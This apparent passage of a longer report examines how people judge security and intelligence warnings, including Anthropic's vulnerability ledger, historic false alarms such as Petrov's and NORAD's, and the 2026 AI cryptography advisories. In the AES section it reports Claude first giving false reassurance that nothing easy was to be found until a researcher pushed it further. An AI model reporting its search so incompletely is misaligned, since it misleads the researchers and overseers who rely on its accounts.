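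The policy's pacing conflicts with its deadline, after which Anthropic aims to publish a flaw whether or not a patch exists. The deadline is 90 days for flaws reported in 2026. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, it drops to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, with extensions for maintainers who are making progress. High and critical flaws have taken an average of two weeks to patch, so a team that patches them one at a time could finish about six before the old deadline and two before the new one. Attackers can find the same flaws with similar tools, which is a reason for short deadlines. But unless Anthropic sends smaller batches, more flaws will become public before anyone has fixed them.

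### Figures that outsiders cannot check

Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, objected to having to take Anthropic's results on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data", that almost none of the flaws had patches, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, though one of his readers pointed out that he couldn't be sure of that without the missing data.

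Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, because they would tell attackers how to exploit it. Glasswing's partners also asked for confidentiality at first, a spokeswoman said, and Anthropic later loosened those terms, according to Tech Brew's *the mythos black box opens*. But neither reason applies to how Anthropic chose findings for review, which it could reveal without helping attackers. It could also let an independent auditor draw findings at random from the full list, check them in confidence and publish only the share that were real.

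The ledger solves part of this problem. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a document that describes the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and Claude's severity rating. Nobody can work out the document from the hash. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite the description or lower an embarrassing rating. Any sender with a dangerous secret could use this method to prove later what it had written.

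A matching hash doesn't show that the finding was correct, and the ledger can't confirm the 94.2%. In early November it had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic adds only findings that it has reported or plans to report. Mistakes that reviewers catch before that point may never appear in the ledger. For outsiders to calculate an error rate, Anthropic would have to publish a hash for every finding before anyone reviewed it, and eventually the verdict on each.

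Garrity found other discrepancies. The dashboard counted 421 patched findings, but the ledger showed 202. The ledger also had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, so he doubted the true positive rate, which was then 91.4%. Those entries are weaker evidence of a problem than the mismatched totals, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to its details produces a new hash.

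Patches are better evidence than Anthropic's own counts, because a maintainer who changes the code has decided the problem was worth fixing. Anthropic also calls patches the more reliable measure, though a slow one. The May figures below for reports and patches come from the dashboard, as quoted by the security site Openwall (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
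| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

In May Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to how recent most reports were. That no longer explains it, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the early reports were probably duplicates, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Other maintainers may have judged the flaws too minor to fix, or had no time to look at the reports. The totals don't show how many flaws each explanation accounts for, and the explanations have very different implications for how useful the warnings were.

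### When checking costs more than reporting

Between those two dates, Anthropic's list of suspected flaws grew by about 91 a day. Maintainers received about 21 reports and released about three patches a day. In June, when the list was much shorter, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that reporting the whole list would take 2.4 years. Many of the suspected flaws will never need a report, but the number still unreported grew from about 21,000 to 33,000 in those five months.

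Money could pay for more people to check reports and repair flaws. Stenberg asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts so the project could hire developers. In August, Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, whose purposes include patching and automating repairs, according to TNW (2026). Automation may help with the first draft of a patch, but Stenberg finds that AI patches are usually incomplete. One the scanner proposed for curl would have created a vulnerability.

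Distrust doesn't explain why curl stopped taking reports in July, because the reports had become more accurate. When the team ended its bounty, about one report in 20 was a genuine vulnerability. By the time it stopped taking reports altogether, that share had risen to about one in six, and more than half described some real fault. Between mid-2025 and the following spring, the share of reports that were right tripled. The total grew even faster, so the number of wrong reports also tripled, from about two a week to six, and the maintainers had less time to read each report.

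## Case histories of intelligence warnings

Curl's maintainers could settle most disputes about a report by running the code, but a government warned of an imminent attack usually has no such test and may have to mobilise an army before it learns whether the warning was right. Historians have studied these warnings closely, sometimes with access to secret files, so they can often tell what the recipients knew and why they did or didn't believe the warnings.

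### Lost signals and bad decisions

Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages. One message asked the Japanese consulate in Honolulu to report exactly where ships lay in the harbour. After the attack this looked like an obvious warning, but Tokyo had also been asking about ships in other ports. Roberta Wohlstetter argues in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that the United States had plenty of evidence, but that the true signals were lost in "noise", meaning signs that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. The relevant signals became clear only after the attack. The evidence was also spread across several agencies, and secrecy rules kept some of it from people who needed it.

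False alarms played a part too. About an hour before the bombs fell, an American destroyer reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, later testified that he waited for confirmation because there had been so many false submarine reports. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people tend not to act until they are certain the crisis is real, and by then they have usually missed their chance.

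In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts puts more of the blame on leaders. They often dismiss correct estimates, so intelligence failures are usually policy failures too. Betts also thinks that no reorganisation can prevent such failures. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, which make leaders less responsive. Better sorting of the evidence might have prevented the surprise in cases that fit Wohlstetter's explanation, but in cases that fit Betts's, leaders would probably have dismissed well-sorted evidence too.

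### Israel's two alarms in 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt planned to attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, doubted that war was coming, and none came. In the usual account, this expensive false alarm made Israel's leaders reluctant to mobilise again in October, and they were readier to accept Zeira's reassurance because he had been right in the spring.

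*The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception* uses records from the time to dispute this. It argues that the spring measures were mostly long-term preparations, and that the army called up reservists for an Independence Day parade. Israeli intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt, an assumption known as "the conception". After Libyan and Iraqi warplanes arrived in Egypt in April, the conception no longer ruled out war. If this account is right, the spring alarm is poor evidence for a cry-wolf effect. It is also unclear whether Egypt meant to attack in May, so the warning may not have been false when Israel received it.

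On 5 October, military intelligence circulated a long list of Egyptian and Syrian preparations for an attack, but still judged war unlikely. By then, five of its six senior analysts for the two countries thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read the report did not know this. A sentence on how the analysts were divided would have helped them more than the agreed conclusion. American analysts made the same mistake, judging that there would be no attack despite "plentiful" and "ominous" signs, according to a US post-mortem quoted by The Intercept (2023).

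At 3:50 the next morning, an aide woke the prime minister, Golda Meir, with a message from the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. A highly placed Egyptian source expected an attack that evening. The full report put the chance at 99%, leaving 1% in case Egypt's president changed his mind, according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. Meir approved a large mobilisation that morning, but the attack began at about 2 p.m., before most reservists could reach the front.

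Elazar acted before he was certain of war. On 5 October he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line (Even, 2019, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*). These steps cost far less than calling up the reserves, so they were worth taking at a much lower probability of war.

Historians still disagree about who was at fault and what warnings were given before the Yom Kippur War. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) holds the generals as responsible as the intelligence officers, because they also missed a change in Egypt's strategy. Brookings' *Enigma* describes a continuing controversy over whether King Hussein of Jordan explicitly warned Meir.

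### Missile alarms with a second set of sensors

The American officers who watched for a Soviet nuclear attack had only minutes to decide, but they could check an alarm in two independent ways. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars later track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, gives unusually complete figures for how often officers needed to check. Between January 1979 and June 1980, they held 3,850 conferences, about seven a day, to discuss unusual readings or changes to the sensors. They treated 147 of these as possible threats to North America. Only four led to a conference with more senior people, and none reached the final stage, which would have included the president.

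On 9 November 1979, a simulated mass attack somehow got into the live warning system. Ten fighter jets took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in a memo to President Carter, attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), that within a minute officers at other command centres had noticed that the satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. Radars had not detected any of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on the display either. Brown wrote that officers established in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. But a later summary by the National Security Archive, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, states that NORAD, the command that runs the warning system, concluded after eight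 minutes that an attack was under way.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD began replacing zeros with twos in the messages that told other command posts how many missiles were coming. A screen at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and then, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes, for three reasons:

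- The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not change in any pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing very different numbers.

Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes, and Pavel Podvig, in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), finds no reasonable explanation for this. A Pentagon officer called the more senior conference 24 minutes after the first false reading, by which time everyone thought the data were wrong. Three days later the fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Podvig concludes that officers gave too much weight to a display that their own sensors contradicted, partly because their checklists didn't cover what to do when they distrusted a machine. An AI-generated assessment could be harder to dismiss, because calling NORAD would not help if nobody there knew how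 the AI had produced it.

Hart and Goldwater defend the decision to start the engines as a prudent and easily reversed step. But the Strategic Air Command afterwards told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Brown wrote to Carter in *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980) that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one. The senators also worried that officers still looking for the source of false data might mishandle a real attack.

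### Petrov's reasons

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had no quick way to check a Soviet satellite's report of American missile launches. The computer reported one launch, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He explained his reasons in later interviews, including one for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), and RFE/RL also lists several.

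| Petrov's reason | Its weakness |
|---|---|
| The United States would not start a war with only five missiles | He could have been wrong about American plans |
| The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it | A new system can be right |
| Radar operators had detected nothing | Radars could detect missiles only about halfway through their flight |
| The alert had passed 28 or 29 checks, which seemed too good to be true | A real launch should pass them too |

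None of these reasons is strong alone, and Petrov told the BBC that he had never been sure. He put the odds at 50-50 and was relieved only after 23 minutes passed without an explosion. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the satellite probably mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of missile engines. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle, so that a reflection could not cause a false detection by both at once.

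It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, although he is often credited with doing so. The alarm probably went to higher commands automatically, officers at several levels above him would have assessed it, and Soviet plans were to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. His judgement was still correct, and he had no way of knowing what his superiors would do.

Petrov's argument about the five missiles resembles the reasoning of the Israeli analysts in 1973, who also discounted a warning because it didn't fit their idea of how the enemy would behave. He was right and they were wrong, so a warning's plausibility is a poor substitute for independent evidence.

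### Iraq and the evidence that outsiders could not see

In 2002 and 2003, the American and British governments warned that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Much of the evidence was secret. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons came mainly from an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence was questioning. When the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003, he showed drawings of the laboratories. The drawings made the claim more vivid but did not confirm it, because they were based on the defector's account. Curveball later admitted that he had lied, and searches after the invasion found no stockpiles of weapons.

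Outsiders did get to examine one piece of evidence, a set of documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The UN's nuclear inspectors soon found that the documents were forged and announced this less than two weeks before the invasion. Some experts inside the US government doubted other claims. Specialists at the Department of Energy, for example, did not think Iraq had bought certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The public version of the main American intelligence estimate left out such disagreements, so it sounded more certain than the analysts were. The agreement among several countries' intelligence services was also less reassuring than it seemed, because some of them were relying on the same sources.

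### Who believed the warnings about Ukraine

When American and British officials began warning in late 2021 that Russia might invade Ukraine, many listeners remembered Iraq. In February 2022, when a State Department spokesman described a Russian plot without giving evidence for it, Associated Press reporter Matt Lee brought up Iraq's missing weapons.

This time, outsiders could check part of the claim, because commercial satellite pictures showed Russian troops gathering near the border. As The Intercept (2022) reported, the build-up was much easier to monitor than Vladimir Putin's intentions. Governments therefore agreed that the troops were there but disagreed about their purpose.

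| Receiver | View in the weeks before the invasion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | Russia would probably attack | Secret information on Russian plans, and movements of medical and other supplies |
| Estonia | Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from mid-February | The size and readiness of the forces |
| France | An attack was possible, but Russia had better options | Conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much |
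| Germany | Russia had not yet decided | Many other outcomes still seemed possible |
| Ukraine's president | Russia was probably bluffing | An invasion seemed irrational |

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, also feared that public alarm would damage the economy and make people flee, so he had reason to play down the warnings whether or not he believed them. The French correctly judged that the war would do Russia enormous harm, but wrongly assumed that Putin thought so too. New intelligence from allies finally convinced French military intelligence, on the evening before the attack, that Russia would invade.

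American and British officials were right that Russia would invade Ukraine but wrong about when. They expected the invasion on 20 January and again on 16 February, and it began on 24 February. Anyone who dismissed their warnings after the first missed date would have been unprepared. The officials also thought that Kyiv could fall within days, and anyone who trusted them completely might have thought it pointless to send Ukraine weapons.

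### Israel in October 2023

Fifty years after the 1973 war, Hamas surprised Israel with an attack from Gaza. In early 2025, after internal inquiries, Israel's army and its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, reported that both had obtained versions of Hamas's plan for a large raid years before the attack but had not treated it as a realistic threat. Military intelligence believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm, an assumption that worked much like the conception of 1973.

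The night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards in their phones, and the Shin Bet notified other agencies. But Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking, and senior officers who discussed the signs that night did not order a general alert. The earlier activations gave them a reason to doubt this one, just as Kimmel had reason to doubt submarine reports. Unlike Kimmel, they already had a copy of the enemy's plan, so Betts's explanation fits better than Wohlstetter's. These findings come from organisations that were investigating themselves, and they cover politicians' decisions less fully.

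### What the remedies have achieved

Intelligence agencies have tried to make their warnings clearer by stating probabilities. In 1951, American analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior official, then asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Numbers remove that ambiguity and let others test the analysts' calibration. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes tested 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that they were well calibrated, and that where they erred, the analysts were mostly too cautious. This doesn't show that leaders made better decisions with numbers than with words. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* uses probabilities for an earlier decision, whether an analyst should alert a leader now or wait for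 more evidence.

That decision also depends on how firm the probability is, which is why American agencies now try to report likelihood and confidence separately. Suppose an attack is 30% likely, and a government should act if the chance is above 20%. If the 30% comes from a single informant, and a check tomorrow will either raise it to 60% or lower it to zero, waiting a day may avoid a needless mobilisation. If the analysts have already used all the evidence they can get, waiting gains nothing. The government can't tell from the 30% alone which situation it is in. But readers can easily mistake "high confidence" for "very likely", and there is little direct evidence on whether reporting the two separately improves their decisions.

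An appointed dissenter, or devil's advocate, argues against the prevailing view. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit for this after 1973, but it did not prevent the surprise attack of 2023. One failure doesn't prove the method useless, since nobody knows what errors the unit had corrected in other years. Betts counted devil's advocacy among the remedies that are impractical or create new problems. A dissenter who must always object conveys little information by objecting, just as a source that always warns conveys little by warning. Reporting how many analysts really disagree avoids this weakness, provided they feel free to say so.

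Governments can also release the evidence, but the enemy may then work out where it came from and cut off the source. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and Britain accepted some of that risk by publishing Russian plans, though they kept most of the underlying sources secret. American officials credit the releases with helping to unite the allies and prepare support for Ukraine, although these officials were judging their own policy. The releases did not deter Putin or persuade everyone. Officials later released some claims in which they had only low or medium confidence, to get ahead of Russian propaganda. If enough of these prove false, the next release will be less credible.

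### What case histories leave out

Famous failures dominate the record of intelligence warnings. In *Warning Intelligence*, Cynthia Grabo notes that the public probably associates the field with disasters such as Pearl Harbor. A warning that prevents an attack leaves no attack to study, and agencies may keep the warning secret to protect their methods. The warning that Russia would invade Ukraine became a well-known success partly because it did not prevent the invasion.

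Studying only attacks also makes warning signs look more reliable than they were. Suppose a sign appeared before nine out of ten attacks, but also in 90 weeks when nothing happened. Only 9 of its 99 appearances, or 9%, preceded an attack, yet a historian who studied only the attacks would call it an excellent indicator. Finding this out requires searching the files from quiet weeks, which nobody has much reason to investigate. The conference counts from Hart and Goldwater are valuable because they include thousands of uneventful cases.

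Hindsight also affects participants' own accounts. Petrov explained his decision years later, when he knew the alarm had been false, and he may have remembered his doubts about it better than his fears that it was real. If the missiles had been real, investigators would probably have singled out the satellite's "highest" reliability rating as the signal he ignored.

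## The AI cryptography warnings of 2026

Few people yet know whether the most serious of the AI cryptography warnings of 2026 was right, whereas accounts of Pearl Harbor and of Petrov's alarm come from people who knew the outcome. The 2026 warnings came in three stages, and outsiders could check some much more fully than others.

| Date | Subject | What outsiders received | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
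| 28 July | HAWK | A paper and working code | Anyone with a computer, in hours |
| 28 July | Shortened AES | A paper | Specialists, over weeks |
| 30 November | Lattices | Four papers and machine-checked proofs | A computer for the logic, specialists for the meaning |
| 2 and 5 December | Cryptography now in use | Official statements | The US government and people with private access |

### Code for one attack, analysis for the other

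The HAWK signature scheme had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Claude Mythos needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack in July with code that anyone could run.

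The model found the attack on shortened AES in a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers and spent several hundred hours learning the subject and preparing the paper. No computer could run the attack, so outsiders could check only the written analysis. Anthropic was much more confident in a later attack on a shortened version of another cipher, because that attack runs on a desktop computer in under an hour.

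Nobody had to act on either July result, because HAWK was not in use and the full AES cipher was unaffected. Outsiders could therefore take as long as they needed to check the results.

In the AES work, Claude also gave false reassurance at first, reporting that "there's nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. It found the attack only after a researcher repeatedly pushed it to keep looking. Anyone who saw only the first report might have taken it as evidence that no better attack existed. When an AI reports finding no weakness, outsiders therefore need to know how thoroughly it searched.

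Anthropic closed its July article by asking how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with immediate consequences for systems in use.

### Rumours before the lattice papers

Anthropic showed its lattice results to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on the 30th. Rumours grew during those two weeks, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, an older encryption method that much of the internet still uses. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result but that it did not concern RSA. His post was accurate, but it told people that something important was coming without letting them judge it. There were also rumours that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old mathematical problem with large implications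 for encryption.

Wheatley (2026) reported in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* that the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) formed during this speculation. Anthropic then published four papers, of which one described an attack and three supported the security of some lattice systems.

The papers came with machine-checked proofs in Lean. According to Martin, only AI models had checked whether the formal statements matched the papers. Meek and colleagues' textbook project went wrong at this same step.

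A bank also can't tell from a valid proof whether to change its plans. For that, outsiders relied on the panel's judgement that the attack was far beyond practical reach. CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improvements would make the new standards any easier to break. It advised organisations to keep moving to those standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

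CIRG also asked AI labs to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had put into each. Anthropic had reported finding no better attack that would run on conventional computers against any mainstream lattice system. Without a record of the effort, outsiders can't tell whether such a finding came from a long search or is more like Claude's first verdict on AES.

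### A warning about encryption in use

Two days after the panel had calmed the rumours, the US government issued its own warning. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, urged owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It described a "significant threat" and cited discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

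The two statements are compatible, but readers had to work this out for themselves. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. An enemy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them decades later, but few people need to protect their shopping history for that long.

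The NSA named no companies or algorithms. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency also didn't say whether the discoveries went beyond what was already public. Some readers could therefore have taken the warning for a late reaction to the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported two details in *Feds* that suggest otherwise. The NSA wrote of "companies" in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

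Experts searched the guidance for further clues. In it, the NSA told operators to look for several encryption methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from this list that AI had weakened a common kind of elliptic-curve encryption. The list alone is weak evidence, because none of those methods had government approval for national security systems, so the NSA might have listed them without any new discovery. Valsorda also noticed that the NSA now accepted a widely available stopgap that it had previously advised against, which is harder to explain without new information.

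Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, agreed with this reading and later added that a reliable source had told him one such method was "broken". He warned that cryptographers call a method broken if it is weaker than expected, even when nobody can use the weakness against a real system. Bellovin thought AI had probably made no progress against the problem RSA depends on, because the NSA still accepted RSA with large keys.

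These were guesses by skilled outsiders. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the people who knew the details had apparently agreed to keep them secret and risked losing access if they spoke. He adds that NIST's stated confidence seems to concern only the published lattice research, so it did not help anyone judge the private findings.

### How many independent sources?

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. By then the public had heard from two labs, several government agencies and eight large technology companies, but most were not independent sources.

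The agencies had learned of the discoveries from the labs, and they described their reassurance as an assessment made "in consultation with these technology companies", so it rested partly on the companies' own judgement. The eight companies, which included Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the advice to change standards but offered no evidence of their own. The labs also consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", so the similar wording of the December statements adds little independent confirmation.

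Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said publicly that the matter was serious, but after a briefing. According to Nolan (2026), in *This isn't over*, he had told Fortune the day before the official warning that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics behind internet security. Even if he formed that view without inside information, a forecast of what AI will do is not evidence that it has already found a particular weakness.

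The remaining evidence is two separate discoveries and the government's chance to examine them. If both labs found the same weakness, the discoveries are strong evidence, because one lab's error is less likely to explain the claim. That would also suggest that other labs could find the weakness soon. But Anthropic and OpenAI did not say that they had found the same one. If they found different weaknesses, neither discovery confirms the other, and each claim depends on its own lab's work and the government's review.

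The government's support carries weight because the NSA reads foreign messages and may lose access to them when everyone adopts stronger encryption. Schneier wrote that the agency does not make such statements lightly, and Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, quotes the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti calling the warning "quite rare". But Soghoian says many cryptographers distrust the NSA. Governments had also asked the public to accept secret evidence about Iraq, where they were wrong, and about Ukraine, where they were right.

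The labs' own plans are some evidence that they take the danger seriously. The labs moved the replacement of their encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. A company that privately thought the danger was trivial would have little reason to hurry. But the labs would have had to replace this encryption eventually, so the only extra expense comes from doing it early, and in December they had only promised to do so. They might also be hurrying because they expect their models to find worse weaknesses later. Outsiders will be able to check part of the promise by mid-2027, because anyone who connects to a website can see which encryption it uses.

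### Proof without the method

The labs had good reason to withhold the attacks, but they could have given outsiders more to check. Google tried this in March 2026, when it announced that quantum computers could break a common form of encryption with far fewer resources than experts had thought. It kept the algorithm secret but published a zero-knowledge proof, which is meant to show that a claim is true without revealing the evidence. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by Keegan Ryan soon found a flaw that let them "prove" false claims with the same system. Google corrected the flaw in April, but the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days.

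The failure is partly encouraging because outsiders could test Google's proof and discover that it was unsound. They could not do this in December. If the labs' attacks can run on a weakened system, outsiders could set a new challenge and see whether the labs solve it, though this would reveal which system was vulnerable.

A hash would reveal less. Each lab could have published a hash of a document describing its discovery, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so that it could later prove what it had claimed in December. The joint statement contained no hash, and the labs withheld their methods and exact discovery dates.

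### Mixed messages and falling prices

The advisories gave so little detail that they were open to alarming interpretations. Prince called the findings a "big deal" and suggested, in a post he later deleted, that they were worse than a break of RSA. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called changing encryption a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

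In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe the statements of 5 December as an attempt to avoid repeating that week's confusion. A US official told them that "bank accounts are not being drained" and that people did not need to hoard food. By then, cryptocurrencies had plunged and cybersecurity shares had soared. In *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, Sabin (2026) puts the cryptocurrency losses at about $200 billion in 24 hours.

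That drop is poor evidence of how many people believed the warning. Bitcoin had been losing value since early September, and traders who thought the warning was nonsense might still have sold because they expected others to panic. Cryptocurrencies also depend on some of the methods in the NSA's guidance, so their owners had more reason to worry than most people.

Sabin fears that fewer people will believe the next warning, even if it is as serious as it sounds. She cites an October panic over flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The flaws turned out to be harder to exploit than early warnings had suggested. But nobody has measured a cry-wolf effect from these episodes. The December claims known to be false were rumours about the discoveries, not the official warning. Readers who don't keep track of who said what may still distrust the labs and agencies.

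Panic can also make the response more dangerous. Soghoian worries that an upgrade rushed through without years of planning and testing could take down important systems. Suppose moving early costs a bank an extra $1 million, and a successful attack would cost it $100 million. If the bank thinks the warning has a 50% chance of being right, and that attackers would have a 4% chance of breaking in before its original deadline if it is right, moving early prevents an expected loss of $2 million. But if rushing adds a 1% chance of an outage that also costs $100 million, the expected cost of moving early rises to $2 million, which cancels out the benefit.

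### Disclosure and the case for continued research

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for withholding dangerous details while systems are repaired but against slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped found modern cryptography, opposes a slowdown mainly because she thinks people can trust a system only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also doubts that discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

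OpenAI reportedly told researchers to stop working on cryptography. Schneier expects such a halt to help for a few months, until openly available models catch up. A few months could still be valuable to an organisation replacing its encryption, so the value of a halt depends on how soon others would make the same discoveries. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down the labs' AI cryptography research and proposed a right to see future findings first.

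Goldwasser's two aims can conflict, because a withheld discovery doesn't get the open scrutiny that she considers the source of trust. Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them talk. The November review was a partial model for this. A panel with confidential access to the December findings could likewise say publicly how serious they are without describing them.

### What later disclosure could settle

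We can't tell from the December warnings which signal persuaded whom. The government's warning, the companies' endorsement, Prince's posts and the labs' confirmation all came within four days, and no comparable group saw only one of them. An organisation that now speeds up its plans may be responding to the labs, the NSA, a supplier, or the threat of quantum computers, which predates all these announcements.

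If the labs publish their findings, experts can establish whether the weaknesses are real, how serious they are, and whether both labs found the same one. They can also judge whether the agencies were right to deny an immediate threat. Publication would not show whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question that Soghoian says only people with access to classified information can answer.
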